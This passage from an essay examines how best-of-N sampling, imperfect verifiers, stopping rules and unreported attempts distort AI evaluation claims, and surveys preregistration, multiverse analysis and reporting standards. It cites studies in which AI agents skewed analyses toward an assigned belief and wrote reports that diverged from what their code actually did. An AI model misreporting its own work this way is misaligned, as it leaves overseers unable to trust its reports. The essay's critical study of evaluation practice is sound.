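Mayo and Cox contrast the 20 tests with a police search for a DNA match. Suppose the criminal is one of 1,000 people in a database, and the police test them in random order until someone matches. If the test always recognizes the criminal and wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, the first match is the criminal 99.95 percent of the time. Clearing people before the match slightly strengthens the case, because it leaves fewer people who could be guilty. Correcting for the number of tests, as the psychologist should, would be a mistake here.

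The search works because the police know that somebody committed the crime and because the test is nearly perfect. If the test wrongly matched one innocent person in 100, the first match would be the criminal only about 10 percent of the time. Searching through AI outputs is similar when a reliable check exists, except that earlier failures don't make the eventual success more credible, because the model might never produce a right answer.

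### Outputs that anyone can check

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong output. A model asked for the prime factors of 8,633 might guess wrongly 500 times before answering 89 and 97. Anyone can check that answer by multiplying the two numbers, and the 500 failures don't change the product. Earlier failures matter almost as little for a computer-checked proof, once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the question.

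The number of other answers the model gave does not affect whether the answer is correct, but it does matter for claims about how good the model is at factoring or what the answer cost.

### Selection inside the product

Some companies build selection into their products. If a product always generates eight answers and shows the one that its scoring model ranks highest, a test of the product should do the same, because discarding the other seven is part of how the product works. A claim about the product's performance based on that test assumes that users get the same number of attempts, the same scorer and the same settings. The claim is false if the company tests with 64 answers but the product generates only eight.

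The scorer's performance also varies by task, so a best-of-N result on one kind of question doesn't carry over to another. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared ways of choosing among published outputs of older models. On a set of mathematics problems, one scoring method picked the right answer 86 to 93 percent of the time, while a method that relied on model judges did so about 81 percent of the time. On the science exam GPQA, the same scoring method was right only about 43 percent of the time, and a single judge was right 46 to 49 percent of the time.

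Checking can make a product worse. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5 percent of software issues with one attempt at each. When a verifier had to approve the attempt before submission, the rate fell to 25.1 percent, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

### Selection with an answer key

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model from Meta, solved problems in Iyengar's sample of the mathematics test MATH 27 percent of the time on average. With thousands of attempts, it found a right answer at least once on 98 percent of the problems. Choosing its most common answer to each problem gave a score of only about 43 percent.

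The 98 percent applies to someone who can recognize the right answer when it appears, such as a programmer with a complete set of tests. A student who doesn't know the answer would get a result closer to the 43 percent. A report that uses an answer key to pick outputs, and implies that users will do as well, comes very close to p-hacking, because the 98 percent, like the psychologist's 0.05, is a correct calculation for a different procedure from the one readers have in mind.

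### Bug hunting and showcases

A programmer who feeds a program 10,000 strange inputs and reports the one that crashes it has found a real bug. A single crash disproves the claim that the program never crashes, however many other inputs work. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their requirements for attack success rates, because it aims to provide an "existence proof" of bad behavior, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. The number of tries still matters for deciding how urgent the fix is.

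The chosen output has to be a real failure. In the repeated-sampling test by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model judge found a success on 25 of the 50 harmful requests. One of the researchers then read the outputs and informally estimated about 21 successes (42 percent). If that reading is right, at least four of the judge's 25 successes were false alarms.

Showcase samples, like the ones OpenAI published with GPT-2, are evidence that the model wrote the text once. A label such as "best of 25" keeps readers from taking such a sample as typical. Without the label, they may judge the model's usual quality from one output, though that quality also depends on the 24 they can't see.

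### When the verifier makes mistakes

Test suites, judges and scoring models all accept some wrong outputs. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a model's outputs are right, and that a verifier accepts every right output and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the accepted outputs are right.

Drawing more outputs doesn't help. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, τ the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. An output is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar proves that if a system draws N independent outputs and submits a random one of those accepted,

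chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a / s, called the verifier's precision, is the chance that an accepted output is right, and it doesn't contain N. In the example the precision is 9.1 percent:

| Outputs drawn | At least one is right | The verifier accepts something | The system submits a right answer |
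|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% | 9.1% |

With 1,000 outputs, the model has probably produced at least one right answer, but the system will probably submit a wrong one. For 95 percent of accepted outputs to be right, the verifier could accept at most about one in every 19,000 wrong outputs.

Rejecting some right outputs does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejected half of the right outputs but accepted only one wrong one in 100,000 would have a precision of 98 percent, and the system could make up for the missed answers by drawing more samples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise advises that, in systems that sample many times, a verifier can miss correct solutions if its acceptances are highly reliable.

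As with the judges in the attack tests, a verifier is more likely to accept at least one wrong output as the number of wrong outputs grows. If it accepts 2 percent of wrong outputs and a model produces 50 of them, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent. The psychologist's chance of a false alarm in 20 tests is also 64 percent, and the calculation is the same, with the false-acceptance rate in place of the 0.05 threshold and each wrong output in place of a test where there is nothing to find. A developer who reports the one accepted output and describes the verifier as 98 percent accurate on wrong answers is effectively p-hacking.

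The 64 percent figure depends on the verifier's mistakes being independent. If all 50 outputs made the same error, a consistent verifier would accept all of them or none, and the chance of being fooled would stay near 2 percent, but checking again would not help. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight language models, and found that a third of the answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges repeated their errors less consistently, using nine votes raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

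### What failures reveal about an accepted output

An output that passes a sound verifier is correct whether it was the model's first attempt or its hundredth. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong outputs, a long run of failures is evidence that the output that finally passes is also wrong.

Suppose a model gets easy problems right 50 percent of the time and hard ones right 0.1 percent of the time, and a problem set contains equal numbers of each. The verifier again accepts every right output and 1 percent of the wrong ones. If the verifier accepts the model's first output, that output is right 97 percent of the time, because the problem is almost certainly an easy one. If the first acceptance comes on the tenth attempt, the output is right 17 percent of the time, and if it comes on the twentieth, 9 percent.

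*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calls this "false positive amplification". It reports that false positives became more common as it took more attempts to get an accepted output, and that language model judges underestimated the problem. A reader who sees only the accepted output can't tell a 97 percent case from a 9 percent one.

Developers also can't assume that a verifier's error rate on an earlier model's outputs will hold for a newer model. In Iyengar's data, the standard tests for the programming benchmark HumanEval accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. The higher rate is dangerous when correct outputs are rare, but it may do little harm if the stronger model is usually right. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, an output that passes tests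 with a 31 percent false-acceptance rate is still right about 97 percent of the time.

Such errors can be hard to spot by reading. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program for a puzzle about removing neighboring pairs of elements from a list to maximize a score. The program passed the benchmark's whole test suite, and only a newly generated input showed that it was wrong.

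*NOVA* (2026) applies this to AI systems that keep the results they accept and build on them. As new correct results become rarer, even a small false-acceptance rate lets invalid ones make up most of what the system adds, and those errors can affect its later output. A company that searches for discoveries near the limit of a model's ability has the same problem unless it can check results almost as reliably as a proof checker.

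### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Many AI testers stop when they get a success, and statisticians have argued for decades over whether that changes what the results mean. Suppose a company claims its model succeeds on 30 percent of attempts at a task. Ann plans ten attempts, while Ben plans to continue until the model succeeds. Both get nine failures followed by a success.

If the company is right, Ann had a 15 percent chance of seeing one success or none in ten attempts. Ben had only a 4 percent chance (0.7^9) of needing ten attempts or more. At the usual 5 percent threshold, Ben can reject the company's claim and Ann can't, though their logs are identical.

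Supporters of the likelihood principle regard this as absurd. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, and the principle holds that data bear on hypotheses only through their likelihoods. If the true success rate is p, the probability of Ben's result is p(1 − p)^9. The probability of Ann's is 10 × p(1 − p)^9, because her one success could have come on any of the ten attempts. The factor of 10 cancels when two values of p are compared, so each result is 3.2 times as probable if the true rate is 10 percent as it is if the rate is 30 percent.

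*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the statistician Jimmie Savage on the principle that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. When he first heard it in 1952, he was shocked that a fellow statistician would propose something "so patently wrong". Years later, he found it hard to believe that anyone still rejected a principle "so patently right".

However, the stopping rule is irrelevant to the comparison only if it depends solely on the data already collected, as *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) explains. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) discusses rules that carry other information about the quantity being estimated. If Ben had stopped early because a colleague showed him private results from the same model, the length of his log would partly reflect those results.

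The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who has written with Cox, takes the opposite view. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she says a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it if it were false. The rule for when to stop testing affects that probability. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), she calls stopping rules "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test", rather than mere intentions in the tester's head.

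The best example against the likelihood principle is a researcher who checks the data after every observation and stops as soon as the result is statistically significant. With unlimited time, this researcher is certain to find a significant result even if there is no effect. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) quotes the statistician David Cox, who thought this was enough to refute the principle.

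Supporters of the principle can reply that likelihoods already limit such tricks. Suppose a researcher samples until the data are at least 20 times as probable under some rival hypothesis as under the true one. The probabilities of all the sequences of results that meet this condition add up to at most 100 percent under the rival, so they add up to at most 5 percent under the true hypothesis. The trick therefore fails at least 95 percent of the time, however long the researcher continues.

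That guarantee holds only if the researcher names the rival in advance. Someone who can search for the best-fitting hypothesis will always find one that fits the data better than the truth. In a later article with the same main title, Mayo (2025) makes a related complaint about Bayes factors, which compare hypotheses by the probability each gives to the data. Mayo argues that tests based on them ignore error rates but still suffer the consequences when selection inflates those rates.

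### Why both sides need the discarded attempts

Neither side in this dispute defends leaving out data. Under the likelihood principle, Ben's log counts as much as Ann's because both show all ten attempts. "The model solved it" leaves out the nine failures, so readers can't work out the success rate from that sentence, whatever theory of statistics they use.

Omitting data can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts in 100 batches of ten and publishes only the best batch, with six successes. If that were the only batch, the result would favor a success rate of 60 percent over one of 30 percent by almost seven to one. But at a rate of 30 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of the 100 batches would have six or more successes. At a rate of 60 percent, the best batch would almost certainly have more than six. Readers on either side of the dispute should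 therefore rule out 60 percent if they know this was the best of 100 batches.

Senn (2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian conclusion about a quantity is the same whether the researcher chose the quantity before or after looking at the data, because the conclusion already takes all the data into account. This argument that selection is harmless holds for the company, which has all 100 batches, but not for readers who have only one.

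Mark Rubin (2026) argues in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that a hidden search doesn't change the error rate of the test the researcher reports. If 20 athletes take a drug test and an official announces only the one positive result, the test is as accurate for that athlete as it would have been if the other 19 had not been tested. He argues that the 64 percent chance of at least one false positive is the error rate for a different claim, that at least one of the 20 used drugs.

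He is right about the accuracy of the single test. But the public wants to know whether the athlete took drugs, and how likely that is also depends on how common drug use is, which the nineteen negative results help to estimate. Similarly, a verifier's false-acceptance rate is the same whichever output a developer publishes, but the chance that the published output is right also depends on how often the model succeeds.

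Rubin accepts that hidden results can mislead people about broader claims. His example is a researcher who tests 20 colors of jelly bean, finds that only the green ones are linked to acne, and announces that jelly beans cause acne. If the other tests were sensitive enough to find an effect, the researcher has hidden 19 pieces of evidence against that claim. An unreported test of M&Ms would make no difference to that claim, because M&Ms aren't jelly beans.

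### A test for disclosure

By the same reasoning, a claim about AI results requires disclosure to the extent that its truth depends on what the claimant discarded. One test is whether the claim could still be true if the claimant had discarded ten times as many failures as anyone thought.

Selecting one output from many attempts doesn't change the fact that 89 and 97 are the factors of 8,633, or that a program that crashed has a bug. But a claim that the model succeeds one time in five could be false if it counts only the selected outputs. If a product generates eight answers to each question and returns the one a scoring model ranks highest, the seven discarded answers don't matter. If the company also tried 30 other scoring models on the test questions and dropped them, those do matter, because the score may partly reflect a lucky choice among the models. When a program passes an imperfect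 test suite, the effect of selection depends on how often the suite accepts wrong programs. If it almost never does, a short note on how the developer measured that is enough. If it accepts 1 percent of them, readers also need the number of attempts.

The comparison with p-hacking holds for success rates, comparisons between models, and outputs that an unreliable verifier picked from many. It fails for outputs that readers can check for themselves, so it is a poor reason to dismiss a correct proof.

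Whether discarding attempts biases a success rate also depends on the reason for discarding them. Mayo and Cox compare choosing a test by its result to a marksman who shoots and then draws the target around the bullet holes. They see no need for a correction when researchers change an analysis for reasons unrelated to whether the result is significant. Similarly, a tester who drops every attempt from an hour when the server was down, without looking at the outputs, doesn't bias the success rate. Dropping attempts that ran out of time may bias it, because models are likely to run out of time on problems they can't solve.

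To apply the rule, a developer must judge which discarded attempts are relevant, and it benefits from deciding that few are. Rubin trusts critical readers to ask why the researcher tested only green jelly beans. Readers of an AI announcement can ask the equivalent question, but usually only the developer has the log needed to answer it. Publishing the total number of attempts, and the reasons for leaving any out, would let readers judge relevance themselves.

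## Preregistration and the reporting of every analysis

A developer could publish every attempt and still leave readers unsure which choices came before the results. If a log shows 40 runs with one prompt and 10 with another, the team may have planned from the start to report the 40, or it may have decided to after seeing the results. Preregistration settles this by having researchers write down beforehand what they will test and how they will analyze it, in a document that a registry such as AsPredicted or OSF Registries stamps with the date.

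Medicine adopted preregistration before psychology did. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Vaccaro also reports that preregistered studies in the social sciences tend to find smaller effects, and more often find none, as one would expect if preregistration restrains p-hacking. But Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility, in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, that careful researchers are also the most likely to preregister.

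### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose a company wants to claim that its new model repairs software better than its old one. A short plan might look like this:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new model fixes a larger share of tasks than the old one |
| Models | Exact version names, with the same scaffold, time limit and temperature for both |
| Prompt | Full text attached; the team tried 12 prompts on 50 practice tasks, using only the new model |
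| Test | 200 named tasks that nobody has run on either model |
| Attempts | Five per task for each model, 2,000 in all |
| Exclusions | Rerun an attempt once if the server fails; count timeouts as failures |
| Score | Share of attempts that pass the hidden tests, averaged over tasks |
| Analysis | Difference paired by task, with a 95 percent interval; claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero |
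| Secondary result | Success within five attempts |

With this plan on record, the company can still drop the timeouts, add attempts until the gap looks significant, or switch to success within five attempts because the result looks better, but it has to disclose these as changes to the plan.

The plan doesn't constrain the company's other choices. The company picked the 200 tasks, which may favor the new model. It also tuned the prompt only for the new model, which the plan discloses but doesn't correct. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers can preregister a poor measure of success or unrepresentative data. A team can also try many prompts and models first and then register the best one, so Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

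### Registered reports and the NeurIPS workshops

The company could also register this plan, get a disappointing result and never publish it. Registered reports deal with that problem by having researchers submit their question and methods to a journal and run the experiment only after the journal has provisionally accepted the paper. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, credits the format to a 2013 proposal by Chambers and notes an earlier version in parapsychology.

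*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people often use "preregistration" for both ordinary preregistration and registered reports. Registered reports take much more work because they need qualified reviewers, while an ordinary preregistration needs only someone to record the date.

Machine learning has tried registered reports, calling them preregistration. After a small computer vision trial in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organizers complain that the race to "beat the state of the art" leaves negative results unpublished, so other groups waste time repeating them. Reviewers judged proposals that contained no results. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 reviewers would then check only that researchers had tried in good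 faith to run the experiments they had promised.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 finished papers. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, but its entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, lists only three finished papers. Because the proposals were public, readers can see that seven results are missing from that list, though some may have appeared elsewhere. Acceptance in advance removes one reason to withhold a result, but it doesn't ensure that the experiments are done. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, had cited strong interest from the community, but dblp lists no proceedings after 2021.

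Preregistration was also new to research on language technology. When van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for it in *Preregistering NLP research*, they searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it.

### Hofman's two forms

Machine learning researchers have a safeguard that psychologists lack, a test set that they are supposed to use only once. Hofman and colleagues show that results can mislead even when researchers follow this rule. In earlier work on social media, researchers could predict with almost 100 percent accuracy whether a post would be shared at least ten times, because very few posts are. With the same data, they could explain only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of shares. Someone who tried both tasks during training could publish only the more impressive result without misusing the test set.

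Their template therefore has two forms. Researchers fill in the first before training, stating what they will predict, which data they will use, how they will measure success and what they will compare the model with. They can then tune the model freely. Before touching the test set, they fill in the second form, which records the final model, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes from the first form.

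Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning use the forms while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers, in 90-minute sessions. Several had to be reminded to commit to a specific choice instead of listing options. One student decided during training that another way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the plan. At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three described steps that would reuse the test data, although they had just filled in both forms. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the forms made anyone's estimates more accurate, but it does suggest that trained researchers can reuse a test set without seeing the harm.

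### Committing to a model nobody can run yet

Preregistration works in psychology because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. With a released language model, a researcher can generate the data in minutes, and so can run the whole study and find a prompt that gives the desired result before registering a plan.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering a study on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis using current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterward counts. Nobody could have chosen the prompts by looking at that model's outputs, so those outputs work like unseen data. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide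 whether a new release qualifies, for example by naming model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model labeled 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI, though all were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3 percent of reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

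| Test | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2–83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the Wilson interval for that 86 percent failure rate runs from 49 to 97 percent.

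The low thresholds make these rates hard to interpret. Tossing a fair coin for each pair of diaries would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31 percent of the time. In the full table of results, 44 of 184 usable diary scores, or 24 percent, crossed the threshold. Among configurations that crossed it on one model, 27 percent crossed it again on the next, so searching for a lucky configuration gave almost no advantage once the researcher had to commit to one, which is the purpose of the protocol. But chance still produced a false effect about a quarter of the time, and only a stricter threshold would fix that. Just two of the 184 scores reached 59 percent, where a conventional one-sided test becomes significant, and the same configurations scored 51 and 53 percent on the next model.

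In the peer-review test, 12 percent of usable scores were hacks, but 26 percent of hacks carried over to other models. Some prompts pushed different models in the same direction, and searching for prompts kept part of its value.

Thomas and colleagues also simulated a researcher who games the protocol by registering the configuration that scored highest on the latest model or worked most often on earlier ones. The protocol still blocked at least 60 percent of hacks. When they planted real effects in the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

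The researcher could instead register many plans in private and reveal only the one that works. If each plan independently had a 27 percent chance of carrying over, ten plans would give a 96 percent chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues answer that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes registrations public after a delay.

The protocol suits researchers who use other companies' models as research tools. A developer can run its own model long before release, so preregistering a launch score or a safety test would require new tasks that the developer has not seen.

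### Running every defensible analysis

Researchers can also run many reasonable analyses and publish all the results, usually sorted from lowest to highest. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and the sorted chart a specification curve. Running that many analyses used to take a great deal of labor, but AI agents have made it easy, which also makes p-hacking easier.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show both effects. They gave agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and a dataset for each. Half of the agents got a short statement of belief on one side of the question, and half got one on the other side. All were told to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. With 20 agents per belief, this produced 160 reports.

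The reports leaned toward the assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link with immigration. The agents' logs show how the gap arose. Two agents found nearly the same negative effect in a simple model and responded in different but defensible ways. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took the effect as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected it came from differences between countries and planned to adjust for them.

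An AI reviewer from a different company passed 86 percent of the finished reports. Three human experts reviewed each of 40 reports. A majority passed 31 of them, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

Miao and colleagues then used the logs to pool the models that the agents had fitted to the immigration data. They added agents with no assigned belief and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. Of these, 71 percent found a negative effect. The middle 95 percent of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error.

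This collection gives a way to judge a published result. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have run on the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the two-sided m-value is 0.04. An m-value is like a p-value, except that it compares the result with those of other analyses of the same data instead of those expected from the same analysis on new data. If researchers reported analyses at random from all those possible, 5 percent of their results would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1 percent would have one below 0.01. Among 897 analyses from 42 human teams, the shares were 13.5 and 1.8 percent.

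Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. Some may look extreme for that reason. An m-value also can't show which analysis is right, because a correct analysis gets a low value if most agents make the same mistake. Still, the collection cost only about $100, and one built with a different company's agent gave the same judgment about whether a result was extreme 93 percent of the time.

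The same method could work for AI evaluations, with prompts, scaffolds and judges in place of statistical models. Vaccaro used 2,430 reasonable set-ups to test whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three language models that agree and present them as a check on one another.

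Thomas and colleagues consider multi-analysis reporting a weak defense by itself because the researcher still chooses which analyses to include. Vaccaro proposes preregistering the whole set, including every model, prompt and setting, along with the rule for combining the results. When agents invent their own analyses, listing them in advance may be impossible, and readers would need the agents' logs. The agents' written reports are not a safe substitute. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a tool for charting the choices in collections of analyses, revealed measurable gaps between what agents' code did and what their reports described.

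### Objections to fixing the plan

Preregistration matters more when experiments are cheap, because researchers can more easily try many prompts and report only one. Some researchers doubt that it is worth the trouble in such cases. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Anyone can rerun such an experiment, but rerunning the published prompt reproduces the published result, including whatever part of it came from choosing that prompt among fifty.

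Exploratory work is a better reason not to preregister. Researchers can't preregister a finding they don't expect, and much of what people know about language models began with unexpected findings. Van Miltenburg and colleagues exempt exploratory work and ask only that researchers label it. If an unexpected finding leads to a claim about how models generally behave, the researcher can preregister a second study to test it.

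Models also change quickly, sometimes under the same name. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that companies threaten reliable inference when they restrict information about how they build and deploy models. Preregistration can't fix that, but Vaccaro's template reduces the damage by asking for the exact version, the date of access and an archive of all inputs and outputs. Frequent releases help the protocol of Thomas and colleagues, since a researcher who registered on a random day in their study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. Choosing the newest model without committing to a plan would not be enough, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

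A vague plan such as "We will use standard prompts and exclude invalid outputs" rules out almost nothing, and Hofman's students drifted toward such wording without meaning to cheat. A good check is to ask someone outside the team whether they could compute the final number from the raw outputs using only the plan. One of the students suggested also logging each step with a time stamp, so that others could verify that the researchers had followed the plan.

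The most serious objection to preregistering AI evaluations is that a fixed plan can miss a capability that a different prompt might have revealed. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of its outcome. The plan would then state how many prompts to try and which practice tasks to compare them on. Vaccaro also allows rules for adapting the test, such as adding context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 percent.

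For dangerous abilities, the plan should set a minimum amount of testing effort and let testers do more. If the registered procedure fails 100 times and an engineer then succeeds with a new tool, the company should report both results and label the success as unplanned.

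## What reporting standards ask for and what reports disclose

A company can follow a registered plan exactly and still publish only a percentage. Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have drawn up several voluntary lists of what should accompany that percentage. The lists share many items, such as the exact model and test, but hardly any cover the attempts a team discarded.

### STREAM

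McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to cover how the reports that developers publish with their models describe benchmarks testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It has 28 criteria, most of which give half a point for meeting a minimum level and full credit for meeting a stricter one. Experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies commented on a draft, and the final version is meant to ask only for details that a team running a careful test would already have.

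A report meets the minimum for elicitation if it lists the methods the team used, such as tools and best-of-N sampling. For full credit, it must also give the time and token limits and the temperature, and explain how the team arrived at its prompts. The minimum for results is a suitable summary of the scores, usually the mean or the maximum, with a confidence interval or something similar. The number of runs counts only toward full credit, so a developer can meet the minimum without disclosing it.

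McCaslin and colleagues wrote an invented sample answer for each criterion, and the samples show what the wording lets through. One gives a score of 47.3 percent over ten runs, with a 95 percent interval from 42.1 to 52.5. Another puts the standard deviation at 8.2 points, which by itself would produce an interval about that wide if it describes the spread between runs (1.96 × 8.2/√10 is 5.1). The interval therefore seems to leave out the choice of questions, and STREAM doesn't require developers to say which kind of variation an interval covers. (A table elsewhere in the standard presents the same score and interval as the mean of five runs. Readers can catch that sort of slip only when the number of runs is in print.)

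Another sample answer describes best-of-5 sampling, followed by up to three extra responses on questions where the model had scored low. Retrying only those questions can raise the overall score but not lower it. Readers can allow for this because the sample answer states the rule.

### Guidance from governments

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Kenya and the European Union. It tells evaluators to document how many attempts they make at each item and how they combine the results, because pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things. It also tells them to record each prompt change, the reason for it and its effect, and the settings they tried and discarded.

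The network recommends dividing a test into three parts. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the items, and compute the final score on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. On a 200-item test, that leaves about 50 items for scoring. If the model succeeds 60 percent of the time, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all 200 items. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that a very large test doesn't need such a large tuning set.

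Most of this advice is about keeping records, and much less of it is about publishing them. The document also excludes red teaming and agent tests, where the number of attempts often matters most, although according to the document many of its practices apply to agents too.

The network built partly on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) mentions the draft's limits on the tokens, time and money an agent may use, and its conditions for when the agent should stop. Princeton University offered NIST research on agent reliability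 in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In July, NIST published the first draft of a separate guide, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026).

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out the Canadian AI Safety Institute's principles. Under these principles, evaluators should state a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. Almost every evaluation should have a confidence interval. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74 to 89 percent. ISED explains this as the range to expect with a different set of similar questions, which is a clearer account of what an interval means than STREAM gives.

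ISED also notes that evaluators may need to withhold dangerous test content, jailbreak techniques, and test questions that could end up in training data from the public. The number of attempts reveals none of these, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit it.

### Cards and checklists

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, including who the auditors were, who chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. For technical details, it refers auditors to existing guidance on each type of test. An audit card can therefore be complete without stating the number of attempts, although the compute and time available limit how many there could have been.

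*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) presents a website that collects published scores and shows which details are missing from each. The team reviewed 52 papers to decide what a good record should contain, but the site's automatic reproducibility check looks only for the temperature and the limit on output length. For agent benchmarks, it also looks for the test software, the plan and the resource limits.

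Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, wrote a checklist for agent tests after comparing two SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model. The scores were about ten points apart, and the two reports used different scaffolds. Neither report gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

The table compares how these lists cover sampling. "Final prompt" means that a list covers disclosure of the prompt but not of the ones the team rejected.

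| | Number of attempts | Aggregation rule | Prompt search | Discarded attempts | Uncertainty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Full credit only | Yes | Full credit only | No | Yes | Limits only |
| International network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Discarded settings | Yes | No |
| Canadian principles | No | Yes | Final prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluation Cards' automatic check | No | No | No | No | No | Limits, for agents |
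| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checklist | Yes | Yes | Final prompt | No | No | Yes |

Only Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the amount actually spent, in tokens, time and dollars. Their checklist has no line for uncertainty, so a team could complete it for a single run on 20 tasks without reporting an error bar.

### Discarded attempts

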